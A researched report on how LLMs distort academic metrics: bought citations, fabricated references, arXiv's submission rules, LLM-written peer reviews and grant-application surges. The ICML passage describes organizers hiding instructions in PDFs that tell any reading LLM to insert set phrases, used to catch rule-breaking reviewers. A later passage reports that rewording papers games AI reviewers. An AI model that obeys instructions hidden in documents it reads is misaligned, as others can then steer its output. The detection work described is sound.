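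The three then investigated the researcher who benefited most from that list. One of this person's conference papers had 91 citations, all but four of them from preprint servers, mainly arXiv, SSRN, Authorea and Cambridge. Fifteen of the citing papers on SSRN were fakes, which Liebel traced to the originals by searching for distinctive terms an LLM would be unlikely to change. The arXiv papers are harder to explain, because Liebel opened each one that supposedly cited the conference paper and found no such citation.

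Nobody knows who uploaded the fake papers. The researcher denies involvement and says they noticed the strange citations in November 2025, closed their Google Scholar profile and asked SSRN to remove the papers. A second researcher who gained citations also denied involvement and complained to SSRN.

A researcher who ordered fake citations would probably deny it too, but benefiting from them doesn't prove that someone ordered them, because nobody needs permission to cite another person's work. A citation seller may add other people's work to a reference list to make the list look natural. Someone could also plant fake citations to make a rival look like a cheat, a danger that Labbé pointed out in 2010.

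Responsibility is clearer when people upload the documents under their own names. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) reports that a postdoc at Zhejiang University posted ten short documents in two days on TechRxiv, a preprint server run by the engineering association IEEE. Five of them each cited 37 papers, all of which had the postdoc as an author. In the other five, the postdoc's own papers made up nearly two-thirds of the references. The postdoc's citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. If all ten reference lists were about the same length, the documents supplied roughly 300 citations, which is only part of the increase.

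The postdoc's h-index was 19 in September 2025. Excluding self-citations lowered it to 13, and also excluding sources with little or no peer review lowered it to 9. This test is harsh because most researchers cite themselves and the second step also removed conference papers, which are important in some technical fields. The postdoc didn't respond to Retraction Watch's questions, and no evidence shows whether an LLM wrote the documents.

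### Finding bought citations

Citation sellers leave patterns when they reuse the same reference list. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, began looking for these patterns after one of them found a nonsensical paper on Google Scholar with their name on it. They traced it to a suspicious ResearchGate account, found four similar accounts and collected 2,988 papers that the five had uploaded. About 1,000 of the papers seem to exist to boost citations. Many of the rest appear to be genuine older papers uploaded to make the accounts look credible.

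The researchers found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had 436 citations on ResearchGate, and 224 of them came from these groups. The researchers could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that look identical may differ in the references they couldn't collect. But they ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers, which also had incomplete reference lists, and found only about a ninth as many groups per paper, most of them small.

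Ibrahim and colleagues propose a measure, the c²-index, that databases could publish for every researcher. It is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the researcher at least *n* times. In the example with twelve papers and ten uploads, it is 10. They calculated it for scientists with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and 99% scored 12 or less. The five suspicious authors from Google Scholar scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates score over 40 because other scientists often cite many of their papers together, but these bulk citations are a small share of the laureates' total citations.

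The c²-index would catch careless sellers, but others could avoid detection by spreading the same 120 citations across 120 documents that each cite one paper, which would give an index of 1. This takes twelve times as many documents, which would be expensive if people had to write them but costs little with an LLM.

Bulk citation was also common before ChatGPT. In the database that Microsoft stopped updating at the end of 2021, 485 scientists had both a high c²-index and a high share of bulk citations, a combination as extreme as that of four scientists involved in public scandals. Some of the 485 may be innocent. Nobody has measured how much the number of fake citations has grown since.

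### What Google, preprint servers and universities have done

Google has done very little that outsiders can see. Pranksters gave a cat named Larry an h-index of 12 by uploading 12 fake papers that cited one another, according to Reason's *This Cat Gamed the Academic Publishing System*. Google removed Larry's citations within a week. But about a year later, Richardson found that Google still hadn't removed any citations from papers that he and others had shown to be bought.

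Google Scholar also leaves large accidental errors in place. Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025) reports that a professor of education ranked highly in "educational leadership" mainly because of papers on nuclear physics. Another scholar topped that list because of more than 80,000 citations to a research guide they had only translated. If Google misses errors this large at the top of its own rankings, it is unlikely to notice a few hundred fake citations further down.

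Richardson wants Google to remove citation metrics from profiles. This would make the metrics less convenient to use, but other tools were already calculating h-indexes from Scholar's data in 2010, before the profiles existed.

Preprint servers have responded unevenly. SSRN removed all 15 of the reworded papers, the last four after Retraction Watch asked about them. PhilPapers, a philosophy index through which the two fake journals had reached Google Scholar, deleted all the journals' articles within a week of Richardson's post. A year after receiving a complaint, IEEE was still investigating the postdoc's ten documents, and all ten were still online.

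Removing a paper may not help much if Google Scholar keeps counting its citations, as it did after Authorea deleted papers. Google warns that updates to papers Scholar already lists usually take six to nine months. Even if Scholar eventually dropped the citations, they could last long enough to help someone get a job.

Some universities, including UBC through its library, warn researchers that computer-generated documents can raise an h-index based on Google Scholar. But most promotion policies still mention citation metrics, including about 92% of those examined in a 2025 review cited by Smarsly. We can't tell from these mentions how much weight the metrics carry, and no study cited here followed candidates with inflated counts to see whether they were hired more often. The harm to hiring is an inference, though a reasonable one given how many people look at these numbers.

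Committees could use Scopus instead, where the postdoc's h-index was 14 in late 2025, compared with 21 on Google Scholar. But Scopus can miss legitimate work that Scholar includes, and it offers less protection when a seller plants citations in journals it covers. Opening a few of the citing papers would often reveal more, since 29 references to one person in a two-page paper are easy to notice. But committees use citation counts to save time, so one with 300 applicants is unlikely to check the citing papers for each of them.

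## Polished prose as a sign of good research

A committee that doesn't trust publication or citation counts can read a few of the papers. But judging the research properly may take a specialist many hours, so readers also go by the writing. Precise prose about a difficult subject used to be a rough sign of careful work, because authors usually had to know the subject well to write that way. This sign can fail even without cheating, because good and bad papers will start to sound alike if honest authors ask an LLM to improve their drafts.

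Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 676,000 from SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

### Detecting LLM use from abstracts

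The researchers couldn't ask all these authors about LLM use, so they inferred it from the abstracts. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human abstracts and 20 of every 1,000 rewritten ones. A new abstract containing the word is then more likely to have been written with an LLM's help. One word is weak evidence, so the researchers combined all the words in an abstract into a score. They counted an author as an LLM adopter from the first preprint whose score passed a threshold.

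They then compared the adopters' output with that of similar non-adopters. If adopters went from 10 papers a year to 15 while non-adopters went from 10 to 11, adoption would be associated with a 36% increase (15/11). The actual estimates were 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. These figures exclude research on AI itself, which was growing quickly anyway.

This method could exaggerate the increase. An author who posts more papers has more chances to be flagged, and the first flag always falls in a month when the author posted something, so a busy spell could look like an effect of adopting an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found an increase with every detection method and threshold they tried, but its size varied.

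### Complex writing now points the other way

To measure how complex the writing was, the researchers used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43, and one with 28 words and 2 syllables scores about 9. The researchers flipped the sign, so a higher number means more complex writing. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

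Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Both patterns held on all three servers. LLM-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average. The reversal also appeared when the researchers counted promotional words or certain grammatical constructions instead of measuring complexity.

Publication by a fixed date is a crude measure of quality, because a preprint from January 2023 had almost 18 months to get published, while one from May 2024 had only a few weeks. The researchers adjusted for the month and the field, and also checked their result on 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. More complex writing was associated with higher scores for human-written papers and lower scores for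 LLM-assisted ones.

If LLMs had only made complex prose effortless for everyone, then under Spence's model it should have become useless to reviewers for judging quality, rather than a bad sign. Kusumegi and colleagues think that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. Authors with little to report may let the LLM do more of the writing, in which case the complexity of an LLM-assisted paper partly measures how much of it the LLM wrote.

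Alternatively, reviewers may have recognized the style and marked it down. Both measures of quality depend on people who had read the prose, so the data can't rule this out. Either way, the polished prose can't have misled these reviewers much, since they gave the papers lower scores. The main harm was probably wasted time, because they had to read further into a bad paper before they could tell it was bad.

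Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown that LLM use is the cause. Authors chose whether to use an LLM, and the detector was run only on abstracts and probably missed people who heavily edited the LLM's text. The data also end before models could reason at length or search the literature by themselves. The journalist Gault (2026) reports that by 2026 researchers were also using LLMs to analyze data, write code and design parts of experiments. LLM-assisted papers from 2026 could therefore be better or worse than the ones in this study.

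### Who gained from the change

Output rose most among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, by about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 40% on bioRxiv and 46% on SSRN. Names and institutions are a rough guide to native language, but the pattern makes sense because an LLM saves the most work for people who find writing in English hard.

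Polished prose was partly a measure of how well a researcher wrote English, so a good biologist in Seoul could look worse than a mediocre one in Boston. When polish stopped being a useful sign of good research, reviewers lost some of that bias, which is a real benefit.

The study also found that LLMs may lead people to read more widely. The researchers used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare visitors from Bing and Google before and after February 2023, when Bing added an AI chatbot. Bing's visitors then opened 26% more books than the comparison with Google would predict, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who adopted LLMs also cited more books and somewhat newer work, and didn't favor famous papers.

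### Falling back on pedigree

Kusumegi and colleagues predict that editors and reviewers who can't use prose as a shortcut for judging research may rely more on who the authors are and where they work. An affiliation with a famous university is an attractive sign because an LLM can't produce one. But relying on it would hurt the authors who gained the most from LLMs. A researcher at an unknown institution would be able to write fluent English, but readers would no longer give credit for it.

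Kusumegi and colleagues did not test this prediction. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers have some protection, though many journal editors see the names when they decide which papers to send out for review. arXiv has moved slightly toward relying on pedigree. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. A newcomer who knows nobody in the field will find an endorsement harder to get than a student in a well-connected lab will.

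### References to papers that don't exist

A reference list is another sign of care, because it suggests that the authors have read the work they cite. LLMs can make up references with a plausible title, journal and date, and an author who doesn't check them may publish them.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in *Fabricated citations*. Their software compared the title of each reference that had a PubMed identifier with the record under that identifier. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases, including Google Scholar, and classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

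In a hand-checked sample, 91% of the software's verdicts were right. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The worst example in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) is a paper on a type of urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works.

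Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They measured the share they couldn't find anywhere and subtracted the pre-LLM share, which came from typos and obscure sources. They estimate that these four collections gained about 147,000 made-up references in 2025. In August of that year, the rate of made-up references was 1.91% on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv.

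The two studies' estimates differ much more than they appear to. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 PubMed Central papers in late 2025. The papers they studied had an average of 39 references that the software could check, so about 0.013% of those references were fabricated. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive is about 20 times as high.

The lower figure probably misses many fake references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so Topaz and colleagues could catch a reference to it only if the reference had a wrong identifier. They excluded the 23% of references without an identifier, which probably include many of the fakes. The higher figure could include some real sources that are missing from the databases, if authors now cite more of them. But both studies found a steep rise that began around the middle of 2024, so the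 rise is much more certain than either figure.

Zhao and colleagues link the rise in made-up references to LLMs. These references were more common in fields with more LLM use and in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of it. They were also spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that many authors were a little careless, since a few fraudsters would have produced some papers full of fakes. Topaz and colleagues add that increased paper mill activity could have contributed.

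Researchers who cited made-up work had published much less than others before 2023, but they had nearly caught up by 2025. The made-up references tended to credit researchers who were already prominent, and so did the real references in the same papers. This seems to conflict with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that LLM adopters cite less famous work. The findings may differ because Kusumegi and colleagues looked at all adopters, while Zhao and colleagues looked at papers whose authors hadn't checked what the LLM gave them.

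Reviewers rarely catch fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with references they couldn't find, and 85% of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, after three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference.

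Fake references don't help their authors much, so most are probably accidents rather than gaming. They are useful to editors, because software can check whether a paper exists far more easily than whether an argument is sound. But once journals check references automatically, careless authors can run the same check before they submit. Their references will then be real, but readers still won't know whether the authors have read them.

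### arXiv's new rules

arXiv doesn't do peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. Between September 2024 and September 2026, monthly submissions rose from 20,569 to 40,363, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its latest rule. Those 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

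The first restriction came in autumn 2025, when arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles, which summarize other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, without proof that they had already passed peer review. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Surveys and position papers are especially easy to produce with an LLM because they don't need new results. The endorsement rule for new authors followed in January 2026.

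In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked an LLM's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section, gave examples such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the evidence and that authors can appeal. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

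The ban avoids the errors of AI-text detectors because it depends on mistakes that anyone can verify. But it catches only people who didn't read their own paper. An author who deletes the chatbot's notes and checks the references can still submit a fluent paper with no substance. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of made-up references in arXiv submissions got through moderation, although rejected papers had a much higher rate of them than accepted ones.

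Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. The monthly cap covers every field, and Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count toward it. An older limit of three papers under consideration at once, which the technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) dates to 2024, still applies. Boboris describes the monthly cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, so other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

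A cap of two submissions a month gives people a reason not to submit a bad paper, since it would use up half of their allowance. But the cap applies to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. A group of five people who each submit two papers a month could post 120 a year.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its cap of 24 papers a year per author. That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap can't do much about growth that comes from many people each writing a little more, such as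 authors who go from three papers a year to four.

Avasthi, a scientist who opposes the cap, objects that it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. Someone with AI tools and an automated lab may be able to produce good results much faster than two papers a month. The objection is fair for the best users of AI, and there will probably be more of them. But moderators' time is limited whatever arXiv does, and without a cap the most frequent submitters would take up most of it.

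### Peer reviews written by LLMs

Two of arXiv's rules leave the checking to peer reviewers, who are also overloaded. AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that unpaid graduate students and junior researchers do much of the reviewing and have an obvious reason to hand it to an LLM.

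Many peer reviewers use LLMs to write their reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram classified over 21% of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as LLM-generated and found partial LLM use in another 39%. *AI-assisted peer review* cites an estimate that, a few years earlier, LLMs had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences.

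The best evidence comes from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with 24,661 submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports an experiment, run with the conference's organizers, that compared two policies. One banned LLMs entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified only 52.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban, and 37.0% under the looser policy. Weighting these results by the number of papers under each policy, reviewers probably used LLMs in about 57% of all reviews.

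Some reviewers under the ban may have used only a grammar checker, which the rules allowed but which might have triggered the detector. But in an anonymous survey that excluded everyone the conference had already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

To catch violators, the organizers hid instructions in each PDF that told any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases. The conference then rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who had been required to review because they had submitted papers themselves. The difference between 1.5% and the detector's 48% shows how easily reviewers could break the rule without getting caught.

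The policy made almost no difference to the results. Papers whose authors allowed either policy got an average score of 3.31 out of 6 when the organizers randomly put them under the ban, and 3.32 otherwise. About 27% were accepted in both groups. This is only somewhat reassuring, because both groups contained a lot of AI-written reviews. In a second comparison, which randomly assigned the reviewers, the share of reviews with AI involvement differed by only 13 percentage points. Even if AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, the two groups' averages would differ by about 0.06, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

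### When both sides automate

Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper because each may notice something the others miss. If three independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same model, and it also has a 50% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all three miss it stays near 50%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) finds that the AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 were unusually similar to one another, so this is a realistic concern. An editor may mistake three such reviews for independent opinions.

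Automated reviewing could also make polished prose an advantage again. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording a paper without changing its science can raise the scores AI reviewers give it. The human reviewers at ICLR 2024 gave lower scores to complex LLM prose, but an author who expects an AI reviewer has a reason to choose wording that it will score highly.

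Young researchers learn to judge research partly by closely reading other people's unpublished work, so those who leave their reviewing to an LLM get less practice.

On the other hand, human reviewing was never very good. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers planted a flaw and only one of 79 human reviews pointed it out. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure the two researchers could construct. Other comparisons are less one-sided. For 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

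Even if an AI review is better than the average human one, editors need to know which kind they are reading. For its 2026 conference, AAAI sent out 22,977 papers for full review and gave each one a clearly labeled AI review alongside the human ones. Its editors could discount the AI's opinion or look into a flaw it had found. An ICML editor who received three reviews under the ban had no reliable way to tell how many people had read the paper.

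## Grant applications

Funding agencies also rely on peer reviewers, who have less to check than conference reviewers do because the proposed research hasn't been done yet. They see a written plan, the applicant's record and sometimes a few early results.

### How panels choose

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three reviewers write a critique of each application. A committee then usually discusses about half of the applications and gives those an overall score, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). For the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, experts score every application and drop those below a quality threshold. The rest get funding in order of score, highest first, until the money runs out.

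Funders usually set the budget before they see the applications, so applicants compete for a fixed number of awards. An applicant who uses an LLM to write a clearer plan may overtake somebody else, but if LLMs help everyone equally, the ranking and the number of awards stay the same.

Naddaf (2025), in *Is academic research becoming too competitive?*, reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, almost doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25. The success rate fell from 36% to 19%, so the number of awards hardly changed.

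Poor odds don't necessarily stop people from applying. The European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant gives early-career researchers €1.5 million over five years. According to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026), the latest round drew 7,710 applications for 373 grants. A 4.8% chance of €1.5 million is worth €72,000 on average, so an applicant still has good reason to spend 300 hours on a proposal. Amanda Crowfoot of the European University Association said that a success rate below 5% may no longer justify the time and money spent on applying. That could well be true for universities as a group, since they can't win more than 373 grants however many applications they send.

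### The growth at 12 funders

The broadest data come from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research funding works. James Wilsdon, its director, and Geraint Rees of University College London collected figures from 12 funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The three-year increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for Marie Curie fellowships.

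The rise from 17% to 57% above the 2022 level is growth of about 34% in 2025 alone, so most of the increase came more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Better models and wider use could explain the delay, but US research funding was also thrown into disorder that year. The 12 funders are RoRI's partners, so they may not be typical.

The Marie Curie numbers below come from Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026), and those for the latest call come from the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026).

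| Call | Applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,039 | 15.8% |
| 2024 | 10,360 | 16.6% |
| 2025 | 17,066 | 9.6% |
| 2026 | 21,627 | about 7% (expected) |

Funders sometimes increase budgets in response to demand. In October 2026 the European Commission added €210 million to the fellowships and a related doctoral programme, enough for more than 700 extra researchers over two years (*Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). But even if all those places went to the 2026 fellowship call, the success rate would be only about 11%, well below the 2024 level.

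### When almost everyone passes the threshold

In 2025, 5% of Marie Curie applications fell below the quality threshold, compared with 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). With 17,066 applications, a 5% failure rate removes about 850 instead of the 3,400 that a 20% rate would remove, and leaves roughly ten applications for every award. Passing the threshold therefore gives the panel very little information about an application, so the panel has to choose almost entirely by ranking.

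Rees calls this "quality compression". Good writing improves the weakest proposals but not the best ones, so the gap between them shrinks. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison starts in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so some of the change could have come earlier, from universities coaching their applicants or from reviewers becoming more generous.

Ranking similar applications is hard because reviewers disagree so much. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) studied the scores of 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers and 0.38 between two members of the final panel.

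If reviewers' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 24% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects something reviewers agree on, and the rest is noise. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises this share to about 49%. If LLMs made the differences that reviewers agree on half as large and left the noise unchanged, the share for the three-reviewer average would fall to about 19%, and the ranking would depend mostly on which reviewers an applicant happened to get.

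The halving is only an assumption. Reviewers may also stop agreeing partly because they can no longer judge applicants by the quality of their English, and losing that part of their agreement would do no harm.

### What the extra applications cost

LLMs can increase the total time researchers spend on grant applications, even if they make each one faster to write. Suppose a scheme used to receive 1,000 applications that took 100 hours each, or 100,000 hours in total. If LLMs halve the time per application but the number of applications rises by 142%, as it did for Marie Curie fellowships, applicants spend 2,420 × 50 = 121,000 hours, 21% more than before. The time per application would have to fall by about 59% to keep the total at 100,000 hours.

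Reviewers save no time per application in this example. If they spend a total of 12 hours on each one, their work rises from 12,000 hours to about 29,000. If the scheme makes 200 awards in both cases, applicants' effort per award rises from 500 hours to 605 and reviewers' from 60 to 145.

Real panels can't take on that much extra work, so they give each application less attention. ERC panels that used to handle 50 to 150 proposals now sometimes face more than 250. The ERC has added panel members, but its president, Maria Leptin, points out in Grove (2026), *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*, that a panel stops working as a group when it gets too large. The ERC has also stopped requiring panels to discuss every project in depth. NIH committees now discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings. Applications in the middle third can still get funding, but they miss the discussion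 that might have corrected a reviewer's mistake.

### The same researchers with more and less AI

None of this shows whether AI-assisted applications do better. The best evidence on that comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which is due to appear in the journal PNAS. Rejected applications are normally confidential, but two large US research universities gave the researchers all of theirs from 2021 to 2025. About 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, and 4,100 went to NIH. The researchers also used the public abstracts of every grant the two agencies awarded in those years, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH.

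Estimates of LLM use based on word frequencies, a method similar to the one Kusumegi and colleagues used for preprints, were flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. The abstracts then split into two groups, one in which almost no text showed signs of an LLM and one in which about 10–15% did.

Next, the researchers measured how distinctive each project was. They used software to turn every abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for abstracts on similar subjects. They then calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before and ranked the abstracts from least to most distinctive.

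Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's applications and awards only with others from the same investigator, because heavy LLM users may do different kinds of research from everyone else. They also adjusted for year, field and the amount of money. They report most results as the difference between low LLM use (the 25th percentile of abstracts) and high use (the 75th percentile).

Projects with high LLM use were more similar to what the agency had recently funded. Among awards, the difference was about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH, and unfunded and pending applications showed the same pattern. To test whether LLMs were only making the prose sound alike, the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites were almost as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more conventional.

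At NIH, high LLM use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. The study found no significant difference at NSF, but with only 1,600 applications there, it could have missed a modest one.

The NIH advantage can't last if every applicant uses LLMs heavily. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 200 grants, and half of them use LLMs heavily. If 22% of the heavy users succeed and 18% of the others do, the heavy users get 110 grants and the others get 90. Once the others use LLMs just as heavily, both groups have a 20% success rate. But if LLMs made the projects more like recently funded work, all 1,000 projects are now a little more conventional.

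### Why this may not be gaming

Qian and colleagues call these results associations. Comparing investigators with themselves controls for fixed traits such as talent, but not for differences between one person's projects. Someone might write an ambitious proposal by hand and let an LLM draft one for a safe follow-up study that mostly repeats an earlier plan. The safe proposal would look more conventional, and perhaps be more likely to get funded, even if using the LLM had no effect on its content or its chances. The researchers also saw only abstracts, and two universities can't represent the whole country.

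NIH grants with high LLM use led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, which makes it harder to call that use gaming. If LLMs had mainly disguised weak projects as strong ones, the funded projects should have produced fewer papers. Perhaps LLMs helped investigators explain good plans clearly, or investigators used them most for projects that were ready to start. In either case, the panel's choice would have been reasonable.

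But a paper count is a metric too, and investigators who draft applications with an LLM probably also draft papers with one. The extra output didn't include significantly more papers among the most cited 5% or 1% in their field. The grants may have led to slightly more research of ordinary importance, or to the same research split into more papers. It is too early to count discoveries that take five years.

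In a large sample, NSF grants showed no difference in the number of papers. Qian and colleagues speculate that NIH may reward safe projects that lead to several papers, and that LLM drafts suit such projects. A count of papers also misses the software, data and training that NSF grants often produce.

### Other reasons for the surge

Wilsdon thinks a significant part of the growth in applications is probably due to generative AI, because the growth began soon after ChatGPT's launch. Wilsdon and Rees write more cautiously in Nature that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" how far AI is responsible. The growth has several other possible causes.

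The number of researchers who won an R01, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s standard grant for a single project, fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. Part of the reason was a new policy of paying for multiyear grants up front, which leaves less money for new ones. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the number of NIH awards fell again in 2026.

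More researchers based in the US applied for European grants, but too few to explain much of the rise in applications. The 2025 Marie Curie call received 998 applications for European fellowships from people based in the US, up 185%. Those roughly 650 extra applications were a tenth of the total increase. For ERC Starting Grants awarded in 2026, the number of applicants based in the US rose from 116 to 169, while total applications rose by 879. The indirect effect may be larger, if Europeans who would have looked for a job in the US stayed home and applied for a fellowship.

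The European Commission also advertises its grants to researchers abroad through its "Choose Europe" campaign, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, attributes the record number of Marie Curie applications to Europe's appeal. Cuts to national research budgets within Europe push people toward the same grants.

Rule changes can also increase the number of applications. Applications for ERC Starting Grants rose by 60% in the latest round, but the ERC had just opened the scheme to anyone who finished a PhD within the past 10 years. Applicants previously had to be between two and seven years past their PhD, as Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) explains. The new window covers ten years of graduates instead of five, so it could account for the whole jump, though not for the increases of 13% and 22% in the two previous rounds, which The Brussels Times' *EU research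 grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) also reports.

UK applications nearly doubled over a period starting in 2017–18, and ChatGPT was available for only the last few years of it. Some of the growth probably comes from falling success rates, because rejected researchers apply again and push the rates down further. When the chance of success per application falls from 20% to 10%, the average number of applications needed to win a grant rises from five to ten.

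The growth is also uneven. Naddaf found that the Research Council of Norway had seen no major change by late 2025, although ChatGPT is available there. Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 31% in 2025 and then by 3.9% in 2026, according to the ERC (2026). If easier writing were the main cause, the increases should be more alike.

AI could still be strengthening the other causes of the surge. A researcher who loses a grant in Boston might once have had time to write only one European application, but can now write three with an LLM. The surge would then depend on both lost grants and LLMs, so it would make little sense to ask what percentage is due to each.

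### NIH's cap and its rule against AI-written applications

In a policy notice, NIH (2025) says AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Since September 25, 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per investigator per year, including those led jointly with others. It also refuses applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are.

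The cap affects few people. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, or 13 in every 1,000. If those 13 averaged ten applications each and the others averaged 1.5, the cap would remove 52 out of about 1,600, or 3%. It stops extreme cases and mainly restricts the heads of large labs with many projects. But like arXiv's cap, it does little to limit the total when many people each submit one more application. By September 2026, NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 funding decisions, exceeding the previous record of 33,640 for May 2026.

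The rule against AI-written applications is harder to enforce. NIH allows AI help for "limited aspects" of an application, so an investigator has to guess how much is allowed. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future grants or end the current one. Some universities have added their own checks. Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop any section, according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026).

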